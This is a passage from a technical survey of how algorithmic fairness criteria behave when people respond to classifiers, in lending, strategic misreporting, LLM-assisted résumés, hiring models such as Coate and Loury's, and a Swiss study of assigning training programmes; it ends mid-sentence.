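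In a single round, the price approaches 100 percent as α approaches zero. This remains true when the two groups' starting distributions are almost identical, provided the lender refuses loans that would be bad for both sides. The price can be far lower over many rounds. Jabbari and Wang study "investment policies", which lend to everyone whose score should rise on average, including people on whom the lender expects to lose money at first. In the earlier example with L = 4, the people who bring these early losses have repayment probabilities between 2/3 and 4/5. If their scores keep drifting upward, they eventually reach the maximum score and become the lender's most profitable customers, so the early losses are small compared with the later profits.

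The proof needs strong assumptions, because an unlucky borrower may default early and never recover. In the version where scores change after every loan, everyone the policy accepts must have a very small chance of defaulting, and each successful repayment must cut that chance by at least two-thirds. People with repayment probabilities between 2/3 and 4/5 default at least 20 percent of the time, so they would not meet the first condition. At ordinary ratios of loss to profit, the theorem therefore hardly applies to the loss-making loans that make the policy an investment.

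Another version drops those conditions but has the lender make many loans to each person before updating the score. The required number grows with the size of the score changes and the number of rounds. Even if a score could rise by only 1 point or fall by 2, the lender would have to make each person about 70 loans per update over 100 rounds. Few people borrow that often, although monthly credit card payments might fit this version better than mortgages do.

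The simulations are somewhat more encouraging than the theorems. Jabbari and Wang followed a million simulated people with synthetic scores through 100 rounds. The investment policy narrowed the gap in mean scores and earned more in total than the three alternatives, one of which maximized immediate profit. Repayment probabilities rose steadily with the score and did not satisfy the condition about cutting the chance of default by two-thirds, so the result does not depend on that condition. However, it assumes that the lender can absorb the early losses and that borrowers remain available for all 100 rounds.

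## Applicants who change their features in response to the classifier

In the lending models, scores changed because borrowers repaid or defaulted. Applicants can also change their features before the decision if they know or can guess which features lead to acceptance. People open extra credit lines to raise a credit score, students pay for test preparation, and job seekers polish their résumés. Research on strategic classification usually assumes that a person makes such a change when the benefit of being accepted outweighs the expense and effort of making it.

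Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, write the payoff from presenting features x′ instead of the true features x as

payoff = f(x′) − c(x, x′)

where f is the classifier's decision and c is the cost of the change. Acceptance is worth 1. People whom the classifier already accepts leave their features alone. Everyone else finds the cheapest change that would get them accepted and makes it if it costs less than 1. Milli and colleagues concede that real people are unlikely to respond this precisely, partly because they have to learn how a new classifier works.

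### Misreporting and improvement

An applicant's response to a classifier may or may not change whether they are qualified. *Unfairness Despite Awareness* (Estornell, Das and colleagues, 2021) studies misreporting, which does not change it. One of the paper's examples is an applicant for social services who misreports their income or number of dependents. By contrast, a loan applicant who finds a better-paid job becomes more likely to repay.

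*Fairness of Learned Classifiers under Performative Effects*, by Günlük, Góis and colleagues, separates causal features, such as income, which affect repayment, from spurious ones, such as the university someone attended, which only correlate with it. The paper proposes two measures to compare across groups. "Improvability" is the share of people who truly improve by adapting to the classifier, out of those who could have improved. "Gaming" is the share of people the classifier accepts out of those who are still unqualified after adapting, which is the false positive rate measured after people respond. The experiments reported so far are preliminary, and in them some classifiers relied heavily on spurious features.

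Misreporting fits none of the three standard shifts. It doesn't change each group's base rate, but it isn't label shift, because it changes the features that qualified and unqualified people present. It also changes how likely people with a given file are to be qualified, because some people who present a good file actually have worse features. Any of the four criteria can therefore fail. Real improvement, by contrast, can be a pure covariate shift, in which more people have good files.

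### Identical groups with different budgets

Jin, Xie and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Addressing Polarization and Unfairness in Performative Prediction* in which the groups differ only in how much they can respond. In both groups, a feature X is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a person is qualified if their true X is at least 0.5. A cutoff of 0.5 classifies everyone correctly and meets all four criteria. Group a has an effort budget of 0.2, and group b has a budget of 0.01. When the cutoff is θ, applicants raise their reported feature by their group's budget times θ.

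If the lender keeps the cutoff at 0.5, applicants in group a add 0.1 to their feature and those in group b add 0.005. The classifier then accepts people in group a whose true feature is 0.4 or more. Those between 0.4 and 0.5 are a fifth of the group's unqualified members, so the false positive rate is 20 percent. In group b, the rate is 0.005/0.5, or 1 percent. The table gives each rate for group a and then group b.

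| | Selection rate | TPR | FPR | PPV | NPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any response, cutoff 0.5 | 50%, 50% | 100%, 100% | 0%, 0% | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Misreporting, cutoff still 0.5 | 60%, 50.5% | 100%, 100% | 20%, 1% | 0.83, 0.99 | 1, 1 |
| Real improvement, cutoff still 0.5 | 60%, 50.5% | 100%, 100% | 0%, 0% | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Misreporting, cutoff retrained to 0.625 | 50%, 38% | 100%, 76% | 0%, 0% | 1, 1 | 1, 0.81 |

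When the cutoff stays fixed, misreporting breaks demographic parity, equalized odds and predictive parity. Equal opportunity still holds, because misreporting can only turn rejections into acceptances and the classifier already accepted every qualified person.

The row for real improvement, which is not in Jin and colleagues' example, assumes that applicants raise their true feature by the same amounts, for instance by taking a course that teaches the skill the feature measures. People who reach 0.5 are then qualified, and only demographic parity fails. The lender sees the same applications in both cases and can tell the cases apart only by waiting for outcomes.

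Suppose the lender now retrains for accuracy. After the response to a cutoff of 0.5, qualified people in group a report at least 0.6 and those in group b at least 0.505. No single cutoff sorts both groups correctly. Group a makes up 70 percent of applicants, so the most accurate cutoff is 0.6. Applicants respond to that, the lender retrains again, and the cutoff moves through 0.62 and 0.624 toward 0.625. It stays there because 0.625 − 0.2 × 0.625 = 0.5, which means the cutoff sorts group a perfectly. A model is called performatively stable when, like this one, it is already the best fit to the population its own deployment produces.

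Group b can add only 0.00625, so the classifier accepts its members from a true feature of 0.61875. It rejects the qualified people between 0.5 and 0.61875, who are 11.9 percent of the group. Accuracy is therefore 88 percent in group b and 100 percent in group a, as Jin and colleagues report. Group b's true positive rate is 0.38125/0.5, or about 76 percent. (Their printed formula seems to add each round's change to the previous one. The result of 0.625 requires applicants to start each round from their original features.)

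The frozen classifier wrongly accepted some applicants from group a, and retraining it caused it to wrongly reject some from group b. If group b were the majority, the cutoff would settle near 0.505, where the classifier would make no errors on group b but would have a false positive rate of 19 percent on group a. Jin and colleagues propose a training method meant to limit such gaps without losing stability.

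### A fair cutoff when everyone has the same budget

A fair classifier can also become unfair when the groups find it equally easy to respond. Estornell and colleagues assume that any given misreport is equally hard for everyone, but let the groups' true features differ. They compare an ordinary classifier, trained only for accuracy, with a fair one trained to balance accuracy against a gap between the groups in selection rates, true positive rates or false positive rates. Both classifiers apply a single cutoff to everyone, and neither accounts for misreporting.

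Their Lemma 4 turns the response into a change of cutoff. Suppose larger changes cost more and each applicant can spend up to B. Then everyone whose true feature is near enough to the cutoff θ will report a value of θ. The classifier makes the same decisions as a lower cutoff θ′ would make on true features:

θ′ = the smallest x for which c(x, θ) ≤ B

If cost equals distance, θ′ is θ − B. With a budget of 0.1, a cutoff of 0.6 accepts the same applicants as a cutoff of 0.5 would if nobody changed their features.

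For an illustration, suppose the ordinary cutoff is 0.5 and the fair one is 0.6, and that true features are distributed as follows:

| Cutoff applied to true features | Advantaged group accepted | Disadvantaged group accepted | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 30% | 25% | 5 |
| 0.55 | 40% | 30% | 10 |
| 0.50 | 50% | 35% | 15 |
| 0.45 | 56% | 40% | 16 |
| 0.40 | 60% | 50% | 10 |

When applicants are honest, the fair classifier has a gap of 5 points and the ordinary one has a gap of 15. With a budget of 0.1, the fair classifier acts like a cutoff of 0.5, and its gap rises to 15. The ordinary classifier acts like a cutoff of 0.4, and its gap falls to 10. The fair classifier is now less fair than the ordinary one, but only because the gap is larger at 0.5 than at 0.4. With a budget of 0.05, the gaps are 10 and 16, so the fair classifier is still fairer, though its gap is twice what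 it was with honest applicants.

Theorem 1 generalizes this by showing that, for some range of budgets, the fair classifier becomes less fair than the ordinary one if and only if its cutoff is higher. The proof uses the fact that the gap is zero when a cutoff accepts everyone or no one and, under the paper's assumptions, rises to a single peak in between. Misreporting lowers both effective cutoffs. If the fair cutoff is higher than the ordinary one, it starts above the point where the gap peaks, so its gap grows as the cutoff falls. By the time it reaches that point, the ordinary cutoff is already below it, and the ordinary classifier's gap is shrinking. A fair cutoff that is lower than the ordinary one starts below that point, so misreporting makes the fair classifier fairer.

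The single peak requires the advantaged group to be underrepresented at every feature value below some point and overrepresented at every value above it. For gaps in error rates, the proof also assumes that group and qualification are unrelated among people with the same feature value.

Theorem 2 gives a condition on the data under which training for fairness can produce a stricter cutoff. It is enough that the gap peaks below the ordinary cutoff, as it does in the table, where the peak is at 0.45. The advantaged group is then overrepresented among people just above the ordinary cutoff. Between 0.5 and 0.6 the table has 20 percent of the advantaged group and 10 percent of the other. A moderate weight on fairness makes training reject these borderline applicants, which narrows the gap. But they now sit just below the new cutoff, where a little misreporting gets them back in. (The paper's Lemma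 1 places the ordinary cutoff where the chance of being qualified equals the base rate. Its proof places it where that chance is one half, which is the correct condition for maximum accuracy.)

The fair classifier can also become more accurate than the ordinary one. Suppose everyone with a true feature of at least 0.5 is qualified, and applicants can raise their feature by up to 0.1. The fair cutoff of 0.6 then makes no mistakes, while the ordinary cutoff of 0.5 accepts unqualified people whose true feature is at least 0.4. Estornell and colleagues prove that this happens whenever the feature perfectly separates the qualified from the unqualified, the fair cutoff is stricter, and applicants can change their feature by a large enough amount. An employer who monitored only accuracy would see the fair classifier performing well and would not notice that it had become unfair.

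### Tests on three datasets

Estornell and colleagues looked for these conditions in data on law students (predicting who passes the bar exam), communities (predicting high crime) and criminal defendants (the COMPAS data). They defined groups by race and first tested single-feature classifiers, using four features per dataset and three fairness measures. The fair cutoff was stricter in 30 of the 36 combinations.

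They then trained logistic regressions, support vector machines and neural networks on several features at once, made fair versions with two published methods, and simulated applicants who misreport within a budget. Reversals were common in the law school and community crime data, whichever model, method and fairness measure they used. In the recidivism data, reversals were "quite infrequent" according to the main text and "non-existent" according to the supplement. The researchers suspect this is because the features that predict reoffending are less closely tied to race than the predictive features in the other datasets, so the people who gain from misreporting would come more evenly from both groups.

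These tests show that the data condition is common, at least for single features. They provide little evidence about whether people would misreport in this way. The features included law school grades and the share of vacant homes in a community, which no applicant could easily fake.

### When one group pays more to respond

*The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan, 2018) shows that if a lender has to use one classifier for both groups, knowing their budgets perfectly and planning for their response does not solve the problem.

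Suppose people are qualified if their feature is originally at least 0.5. To be accepted, members of group a would raise it by up to 0.2, and members of group b, who have higher costs of changing it, by up to 0.05. A cutoff of 0.7 would sort group a perfectly, and a cutoff of 0.55 would do the same for group b. A cutoff of 0.6 accepts unqualified members of group a who started at 0.4 or above and rejects qualified members of group b who started below 0.55. Cutoffs below 0.55 or above 0.7 only add errors. So, as Hu and colleagues prove, every cutoff worth considering produces false positives only in the group with lower costs and false negatives only in the group with higher costs. The same is true with several features if costs are linear.

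If features are spread evenly, equalized odds fails at every cutoff from 0.55 to 0.7. Equal opportunity holds only at 0.55, where group a's false positive rate is 30 percent. Separate cutoffs, 0.7 for group a and 0.55 for the other group, would classify everyone correctly where the law allows them, but the lender would hold group a to a nominally higher standard.

Helping members of the disadvantaged group raise their features may not benefit them. In one of Hu and colleagues' examples, people in group a are qualified if their feature starts at 0.4 or above, and people in group b if theirs starts at 0.3 or above, because the feature understates group b's ability. Without a subsidy, the most accurate cutoff is about 0.40. It classifies everyone in group b correctly but accepts unqualified members of group a who start at 0.27 or above. If the institution pays 44 percent of group b's costs,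 more of group b can raise their features, and the institution's best cutoff rises to 0.55. That cutoff classifies everyone in group a correctly but rejects qualified members of group b who start below 0.35. No applicant in either group gains and some in each lose, since even the subsidized applicants pay more to reach the higher cutoff.

This subsidy improves fairness by one criterion and worsens it by another. The false positive rate in group a falls from 32 percent to zero, which matches group b. But group b's true positive rate falls from 100 to 93 percent, so equal opportunity, which held before the subsidy, now fails. The largest gap in error rates shrinks from 32 percentage points to 7, even though the subsidy makes applicants in both groups worse off.

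Error rates also don't measure what people give up to be accepted. Suppose that people are qualified if their feature is at least 0.5, the cutoff is 0.6, and raising the feature by 0.1 takes 40 percent of the value of acceptance in group a and 80 percent in group b. Every qualified person below the cutoff finds the change worthwhile, so both groups have a true positive rate of 100 percent. Equal opportunity therefore holds, even though a person at 0.5 gives up twice as much in group b as in group a.

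Milli and colleagues call the average cost that qualified people would have to pay to be accepted the social burden, and the difference between groups the social gap. If qualified people have the same features in both groups and group b's costs are κ times group a's, then

social gap = (κ − 1) · (group a's social burden)

The burden rises with the cutoff, so a lender who raises the cutoff to guard against misreporting also widens the gap. Milli and colleagues show that the gap can widen even when both groups face equal costs, if qualified members of one group tend to have worse features. They found that pattern in the 2003 credit scores, where Black borrowers who repaid had lower scores than white borrowers who repaid. In their simulation, every increase in the cutoff widened the gap, although they had to assume what it costs to raise a score. *Addressing Strategic Manipulation Disparities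 in Fair Classification* (2022) adds that a classifier can select groups at equal rates and still impose higher costs on the disadvantaged group.

### Résumés rewritten with language models

A job seeker with a good language model can have a résumé rewritten in seconds, with almost no effort. Cohen, Hsieh and colleagues (2025) study unequal access to these models in *Two Tickets are Better than One*. In their theoretical model, a rewrite changes a résumé's style (its wording and organization) but not its substance, such as skills and years of experience. Like misreporting, it can change the classifier's decision without changing whether the applicant is qualified, even if every word is true. Applicants submit whichever version scores higher. If one group's language model tends to produce better style than the other's, a given résumé is at least as likely to be accepted when it comes from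 that group, so that group's true positive rate is at least as high.

Before building this model, Cohen and colleagues had several language models rewrite 100 résumés and scored the results with Resume Matcher, an open-source program that compares a résumé's wording with a job description. For a product manager job, the stronger models raised the scores of unqualified candidates' résumés to the level of qualified candidates' original résumés. Weaker models made little difference on average, and some résumés scored worse after a rewrite.

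The main test used 520 résumés, half from project managers and half from designers, with one job opening for each occupation. A candidate counted as qualified if their occupation matched the job. The researchers randomly assigned half the résumés to a privileged group that could use OpenAI's GPT-4o. The simulated employer then learned a cutoff that accepted as many qualified candidates as possible while minimizing false positives.

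| The other group's tool | Gap in TPR, project manager | Gap in TPR, designer | The same gaps when the employer also rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 points | 27 points | 5 and 1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 9 points | 15 points | 8 and 8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 4 points | 0 points | 3 and −1 |

A gap of 10 points is large here because the employer accepted only 11 percent of qualified project managers overall. If the groups are equal in size, it accepted about 16 percent of those in the privileged group and 6 percent of those in the other. The employer learned its cutoff from résumés that applicants had already rewritten, so the cutoff resembles the retrained one in Jin and colleagues' example. An employer set on avoiding false positives would be at the strict end of Hu and colleagues' range, where the mistakes are rejections of qualified people who cannot respond.

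The last column shows the remedy in the paper's title, in which the employer runs every submitted résumé through GPT-4o and scores the better of the two versions. Since a second rewrite changes a résumé much less than the first, this mostly helps applicants who had no good tool. The remedy also raised the overall true positive rate, from 22 to 38 percent for the designer job when the other group had no tool. It had little effect when the other group already had GPT-4o-mini, which was free at the time and nearly as effective.

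Because assignment was random, these gaps were caused by the tool and not by differences between the candidates. However, the groups in the test were not demographic groups. For example, a rewriting tool produces a gap between men and women only if they differ in their access to it or in how they use it. The test also used a single scoring program that matches words, which may reward a rewrite more or less than a recruiter would.

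Many employers now screen with language models instead of word matching, which adds another source of unequal treatment. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, took 2,245 résumés written by people, had seven language models write their own versions, and asked the models to choose between them. When content quality was held constant, the models favored their own versions over the human ones, with self-preference rates between 68 and 92 percent. They also favored their own versions over those of other models. An applicant's chances can therefore depend on whether they use the same model as the employer. Simple measures, such as changing the screener's instructions or taking a majority vote among several models, reduced the bias by more than 60 percent. *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (2026) also reports a preference unrelated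 to the candidate's quality.

Applicants with access to a tool also don't always use it. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025) studied an online labor platform that gave some workers a tool for writing cover letters, while employers could not see who had it. Access increased how closely letters were tailored to the job by 0.16 standard deviations on average, while actual use increased it by 1.31. The ratio implies that access led to use in only about one application in eight. A group with equal access could therefore fall behind if its members used the tool less.

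An employer might respond by giving less weight to anything applicants can manipulate. Qian and Yu (2026), in *Screening AI-equipped applicants*, analyze an employer who sees qualifications and work history directly but has to infer other qualities from reports that applicants can manipulate. The more applicants with the same record differ in their ability to manipulate reports, the closer the socially best hiring rule, which counts applicants' costs as well as the quality of the match, comes to selecting on the record alone. Qian and Yu keep a second route for some applicants whose records would otherwise rule them out, because these applicants' reports still carry some information. Selecting on the record would remove the advantage of having a better language model, but it would also put more weight on degrees and past jobs, so any difference between groups in those would matter more.

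## Hiring: how selection rules change who acquires skills

A training course can make a job seeker qualified, whereas rewriting a résumé leaves their skills unchanged. People decide whether to train partly based on how much it would improve their chances of being hired, which depends on how employers select. A hiring rule can therefore change each group's base rate, even if it treats the groups equally.

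Coate and Loury (1993), in *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?*, describe employers who see a worker's group and a noisy signal of skill, such as a test score, but not whether the worker is qualified. Workers decide whether to train before they apply. A trained worker gets the better job with probability TPR and an untrained one with probability FPR, so training is worthwhile if

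cost of training ≤ wage gain × (TPR − FPR)

A group's base rate is the share of its members who are qualified for the job. If employers hired everyone or no one, nobody would have a reason to pay for training.

### Equal error rates, unequal base rates

The classifier from the first example has a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of 0.2 in both groups, so if the wage gain is 1, training is worth 0.6 to any worker. Suppose the cost of training is spread evenly between 0 and 1 in group a, and between 0 and 2 in group b, whose members have less money or live further from a college. Then 60 percent of group a and 30 percent of group b will train.

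| | Base rate | Selection rate | TPR | FPR | PPV | NPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both groups in the training data | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Group a after workers respond | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.86 | 0.73 |
| Group b after workers respond | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.63 | 0.90 |

Demographic parity and predictive parity fail, while equalized odds still holds. (For half of each group to have trained before, training must have been worth 0.5 in group a and 1 in group b. Perhaps group b's applicants used to go through a trial period that revealed exactly who was skilled.)

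Equalized odds still holds because this is a label shift, assuming that newly qualified workers have the same distribution of features as workers who were already qualified, and that the same is true of the unqualified. Coate and Loury build this assumption into their model by letting the signal depend only on whether a worker is qualified, and not on group or on the cost of training.

The assumption could easily fail. Of the 1,000 people in group a, 500 were already qualified and 100 more now are. Suppose the original 500 have degrees, while the newcomers took a short online course. If the classifier relies on degrees, it might select 400 of the original 500 but only 50 of the newcomers. Group a's TPR would then fall to 450/600, or 0.75, and equalized odds would fail too. Workers who learned of this would also have less reason to take the course. A similar problem arises in group b if the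 people who stop training, those with the highest costs, also tended to have weaker files. The remaining qualified people would then have stronger files on average, and the group's TPR would rise.

### Beliefs that confirm themselves

In the example, the classifier stays fixed and the groups have different costs. Coate and Loury focus mainly on employers who adjust their standards, and show that a gap can then last even if the groups are identical.

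Suppose costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1 in both groups, and the wage gain is still 1. Qualified workers pass a test 60 percent of the time, and unqualified workers fail it 80 percent of the time. All other results are unclear. An employer loses five times as much on an unqualified hire as it gains on a qualified one, so it will hire people with unclear results only if it believes that more than about 71 percent of their group is qualified.

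| Workers with unclear results | TPR | FPR | Share who train | Share hired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employers hire them | 1.0 | 0.2 | 80% | 84% |
| Employers reject them | 0.6 | 0 | 60% | 36% |

If employers think well of group a and hire its unclear cases, 80 percent of the group trains, enough to justify the policy. If they think badly of group b and reject its unclear cases, only 60 percent trains, which justifies that policy too. Employers' experience confirms both beliefs, although the groups differ only in how employers treat them. No single employer can fix this by being more generous, because workers train before they know which employer they will meet.

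### How a hiring quota can backfire

Suppose the government requires employers to hire the same share of each group, a rule called demographic parity. If group b makes up less than about 6 percent of workers, the cheapest way to comply is to leave group a's hiring rate unchanged and raise group b's to 84 percent. Employers who believe that 60 percent of group b is qualified must then hire everyone who passes, everyone with an unclear result and half of those who fail.

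An untrained worker in group b now gets the job 60 percent of the time, so training is worth only 0.4, and 40 percent of the next cohort trains. To keep hiring 84 percent, employers have to accept two-thirds of those who fail. The share who train then drops to 27 percent and settles at 20 percent, a third of its level before the quota. Coate and Loury call this a patronizing equilibrium.

At that point the two groups have equal hiring rates and equal true positive rates, so both demographic parity and equal opportunity hold. But the false positive rate is 0.8 in group b and 0.2 in group a, and only 24 percent of the people hired from group b are qualified, compared with 95 percent in group a. Full equality, with 80 percent of each group trained, would also satisfy the quota, but it is unstable here. If employers start out believing that even slightly less than 80 percent of group b is trained,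 their estimate drifts down to 20 percent.

Coate and Loury prove that patronizing equilibria also exist under much more general assumptions about tests and costs, provided the disadvantaged group is small enough. They also show that a quota must eliminate the stereotype if lowering the standard always raises a group's hiring rate, even when it leads fewer people to train. Two groups can then have equal hiring rates only if they face equal standards, so they train at equal rates. As a rough rule, the condition holds when the test reveals little about skill, or when training is a poor investment for the average worker even at the standard that rewards it most. Neither is true in the example. A quota that does eliminate the stereotype may do so by lowering employers' opinion of the favored group.

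Paying workers is more reliable than a quota in this model. Suppose the government pays a bonus of 0.2 to each group b worker who gets the better job. Under the strict policy, training is now worth 0.6 × 1.2 = 0.72, so 72 percent of the group trains. That is just enough for employers to start hiring the unclear cases, after which 96 percent trains. When the government phases out the bonus, the share falls to 80 percent and stays there. The bonus has no effect if employers hire nobody from the group, because no worker expects to receive it. A subsidy to employers for hiring from group b can backfire as a quota can, because it leads them to lower their standards.

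Laboratory results have been more favorable to these policies than the theory is. Carlin, Kidd and Pot (2007), in *Some Experimental Evidence on the Coate and Loury Model of Affirmative Action*, easily reproduced the good outcome of a quota but not the patronizing one, because participants trained more than the theory predicts. They attribute this to a certainty effect, the tendency to overvalue a sure outcome. In *Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action in the Lab*, by Dianat, Echenique and Yariv (2018), subsidies to employers almost eliminated discrimination, and the size of the subsidy made little difference. Neither study involved years of real schooling, where a worker has far more at stake.

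### A parity rule for entry-level jobs

Hu and Chen (2017), in *A Short-term Intervention for Long-term Fairness in the Labor Market*, reach a more optimistic conclusion about quotas. In their model, workers first compete for temporary jobs, where a parity rule requires employers to hire the same share of each group. Workers who are hired then compete for permanent jobs, where there is no such rule and employers look only at each person's record of good results. The groups have the same distribution of ability, but education costs more for members of a group with a worse reputation. A group's reputation is the share of its members who have recently done well at work.

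Without the rule, employers might set one education standard for everyone. Members of the group with the worse reputation would need more ability to meet it, so fewer would qualify and the reputation would stay low. Under the parity rule, employers lower the standard for that group until the same share of each group qualifies, which brings in equally able people from both. As workers from the group with the worse reputation build up good records, its reputation improves and education becomes easier for its next generation to get. Hu and Chen prove that the groups' reputations converge, after which employers would hire equal shares even without the rule.

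The model avoids a patronizing equilibrium because employers can see exactly how much education each worker has. Even a lower standard requires some education, whereas in Coate and Loury's model it lets in people who have not trained at all. The result therefore applies better to jobs where employers can easily verify a credential than to jobs where they have to guess at skill. It also assumes that a group's success makes education cheaper for its later members.

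Hu and Chen also show that the equal outcome leaves nobody worse off than group-blind or discriminatory hiring would, but only if employers want more skilled workers than they can find. Otherwise the additional skilled workers push wages down, and some members of the advantaged group may be worse off.

### When being hired helps and when it discourages

*How Do Fair Decisions Fare in Long-term Qualification?* (Zhang, Tu and colleagues, 2020) assigns each group four probabilities of being qualified in the next round, depending on whether the person is qualified now and whether the institution accepts them. It doesn't model why people train. Acceptance can give people experience and resources that make them more likely to be qualified later. It can also reduce their motivation, since they have already got what they wanted.

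Suppose a qualified worker stays qualified with probability 0.9 if hired and 0.7 if rejected, and an unqualified worker becomes qualified with probability 0.4 if hired and 0.2 if rejected. With a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of 0.2, the group's base rate settles at 63 percent. If the employer becomes more lenient, with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.4, it settles at 70 percent. If being hired has the opposite effect, so that the two probabilities in each pair are swapped, the base rate settles at 58 percent under the first rule and 53 percent under the more lenient one.

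An employer that maximizes its immediate benefit is stricter with the group that has the lower base rate, if the groups' features are otherwise alike. Either fairness rule makes it more lenient with that group and stricter with the other. Whether this narrows the long-run gap in base rates depends on which effect of acceptance is stronger:

| How the groups differ | Stronger effect of acceptance | Demographic parity | Equal opportunity |
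|---|---|---|---|
| Chances of becoming or staying qualified | Leg-up | Narrows the gap | Narrows the gap |
| Chances of becoming or staying qualified | Lower motivation | Widens the gap | Widens the gap |
| Features of unqualified people | Leg-up | Narrows or reverses the gap | Narrows the gap |

These results assume that each policy leads to a single long-run outcome. In the first two rows, the gap may also stay the same. The last row requires the employer's gain from a qualified hire to be large enough compared with its loss from an unqualified one. Zhang and colleagues also prove that when the groups' features differ but the groups would have become equal without a fairness rule, imposing either rule makes them unequal.

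The researchers ran simulations that started from the 2003 credit scores and assumed a leg-up effect. Demographic parity generally led to more equal repayment rates than equal opportunity did. The scores were real, but the researchers chose the four probabilities, so the simulations cannot show which effect is stronger among actual borrowers or workers. They also found that raising any of the four probabilities, for example by offering training to rejected applicants, always raises a group's long-run base rate, whichever effect is stronger.

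### Gaps that last between identical groups

Two groups can also stay unequal even when they respond to decisions in the same way. In *Unintended Selection*, Raab and Liu (2021) study isolated communities that differ only in size and in how many of their members are qualified at the start. People copy whatever seems to work for their neighbors. An institution applies one classifier with a single cutoff to all the communities, and keeps updating the cutoff to suit the whole population.

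Let W₁ be the average success of qualified people and W₀ that of unqualified people. In each round,

new base rate = old base rate × W₁ / (average success in the group)

The same equation with W₀ gives the share who are unqualified. Dividing the qualified share by the unqualified share shows that each round multiplies a group's odds of being qualified by W₁/W₀. This factor is the same for every group because everyone faces the same cutoff and qualified people have the same features in each group, so the ratio between two groups' odds never changes.

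Suppose the base rates start at 0.6 and 0.3, so the first group's odds are 3.5 times the second's. At that ratio, if the first group's base rate rises to 0.8, the second's rises only to 0.53. The gap disappears only if everyone or no one ends up qualified. Equalized odds holds in every round, so a regulator who checked only that criterion would not detect the gap.

Raab and Liu simulated other policies for two groups of equal size. Demographic parity led to a patronizing equilibrium. Giving each group its own best cutoff eventually made the groups' base rates equal, although it violated both demographic parity and equalized odds along the way. Their own proposal, which slightly adjusts each group's cutoff in proportion to the remaining gap, also closed the gap.

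Those adjustments are stricter for the less qualified group. Near the stable outcome, a higher cutoff increases the advantage of being qualified, so more people copy those who are qualified. An institution would have to justify rejecting more people from the disadvantaged group to benefit its future members. Raab and Liu note that the institution could lower everyone's cutoff at the same time, so that nobody loses a place they would otherwise have had.

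They regard complete isolation as their weakest assumption and suspect that even a little copying between groups would eventually close the gap under a single cutoff. Race and sex may not divide people into such separate communities.

### Assigning training to unemployed people in Switzerland

A public employment service can influence skills more directly, by choosing who gets training. In *From the Fair Distribution of Predictions*, Zezulka and Genin (2024) used Swiss records to predict how fairness constraints on the risk scores used for this choice would affect women and men. The scores predict a bad outcome, remaining unemployed for 12 months after a program starts, so a person with a high score can receive help.

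The original data cover about 100,000 people aged 24 to 55 who were registered as unemployed in 2003. The researchers kept 64,296 people from German-speaking cantons and used half of them for the simulation. In this group, 43.6 percent of women and 39.7 percent of men became long-term unemployed, a gap of 3.9 percentage points. Caseworkers had assigned people to one of six kinds of program or to none.

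The simulation had four steps:

1. **Program effects.** Zezulka and Genin used a doubly robust method to estimate how each program would affect each person. On average, vocational and computer courses cut the risk of long-term unemployment by about 11 points. Job search and employment programs raised it by about 2 to 3 points.
2. **Risk scores.** They trained one model without a fairness constraint, one constrained toward demographic parity and one constrained toward equal opportunity. All three were about 64 to 65 percent accurate. The unconstrained model flagged women more often, by 11.6 points overall and by 17.4 points among people who did become long-term unemployed. Its scores were roughly calibrated for both sexes.
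3. **Priority.** One policy, based on practice in Flanders, put the people at highest risk first. Another, based on an Austrian proposal, put people in the middle of the risk range first, on the theory that training is wasted on those with very good or very bad prospects.
4. **Assignment.** People received places in order of priority until the programs were full. They went either to the available program with the best estimated effect for them or to a random one. The researchers also tried programs with two to five times as many places.

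With the Flemish priority rule and the best available program for each person, the predicted rates of long-term unemployment were:

| Program places | Constraint on the risk scores | Women | Men | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in the data | None | 40.4% | 37.2% | 3.2 |
| As in the data | Equal opportunity | 40.9% | 36.8% | 4.1 |
| Five times as many | None | 35.1% | 34.2% | 0.9 |
| Five times as many | Equal opportunity | 36.2% | 33.2% | 3.0 |

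At the original capacity, the equal opportunity constraint left the gap slightly wider than before the system existed. Both fairness constraints produced a larger gap than the unconstrained scores under all the priority and assignment rules the researchers used. The constraints made women's scores more like men's, which understated women's risk and gave both sexes similar numbers of places in the effective programs. Without a constraint, more of those places went to women.

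Zezulka and Genin conclude that the constraints also undermine efforts to reduce long-term unemployment overall, but the figures in the table show little sign of this. At the original capacity, equal opportunity raises the women's rate by 0.5 points and lowers the men's by 0.4, so it mainly shifts the benefit from women to men.

The Austrian rule was no more efficient than the Flemish one. With the best available programs and unconstrained scores, both gave an overall rate of 38.6 percent, and the Austrian rule left a slightly larger gender gap, at 3.4 points. Choosing the right program mattered more than either rule, lowering the overall rate by about 1.5 points compared with random assignment, and by about 3.7 points with five times as many places.

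The predictions come from a formula that combines old data with the new policy:

new rate in a group = Σ P(Y = 1 | group, x, d) · P(x | group) · P_new(d | group, x)

The sum runs over features x and programs d. Only the last factor, which describes who gets which program, comes from the new policy. The formula therefore assumes that the same kinds of people become unemployed as before, that each program works as well as before, and that the records include everything that influenced both the caseworkers' decisions and the outcomes. The records are detailed and even describe the individual caseworkers, which makes the last assumption more believable.

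The results for larger programs are less certain. If a computer course helps people mainly by putting them ahead of other applicants for the same jobs, training five times as many people will help each of them less. The researchers also did not account for uncertainty in the estimated effects, so picking the program with the best estimate for each person probably overstates the gains. The comparison is still valuable because it measures unemployment itself, while an audit of the predictions alone would have favored the constrained scores.

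### Using the response to equalize base rates

When base rates are equal, a classifier can meet equalized odds and predictive parity at once. Somerstep, Ritov and Sun (2024) observed in *Algorithmic Fairness in Performative Policy Learning* that an institution might meet both criteria by using people's response to its policy. According to Penn and Patty's *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026), that approach steers the population toward a long-run state in which the groups no longer respond differently.

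Penn and Patty assume instead that the groups' differences are permanent. People choose whether to comply with a requirement, such as acquiring a skill, and the institution controls the reward attached to a favorable decision. As in Coate and Loury's model,

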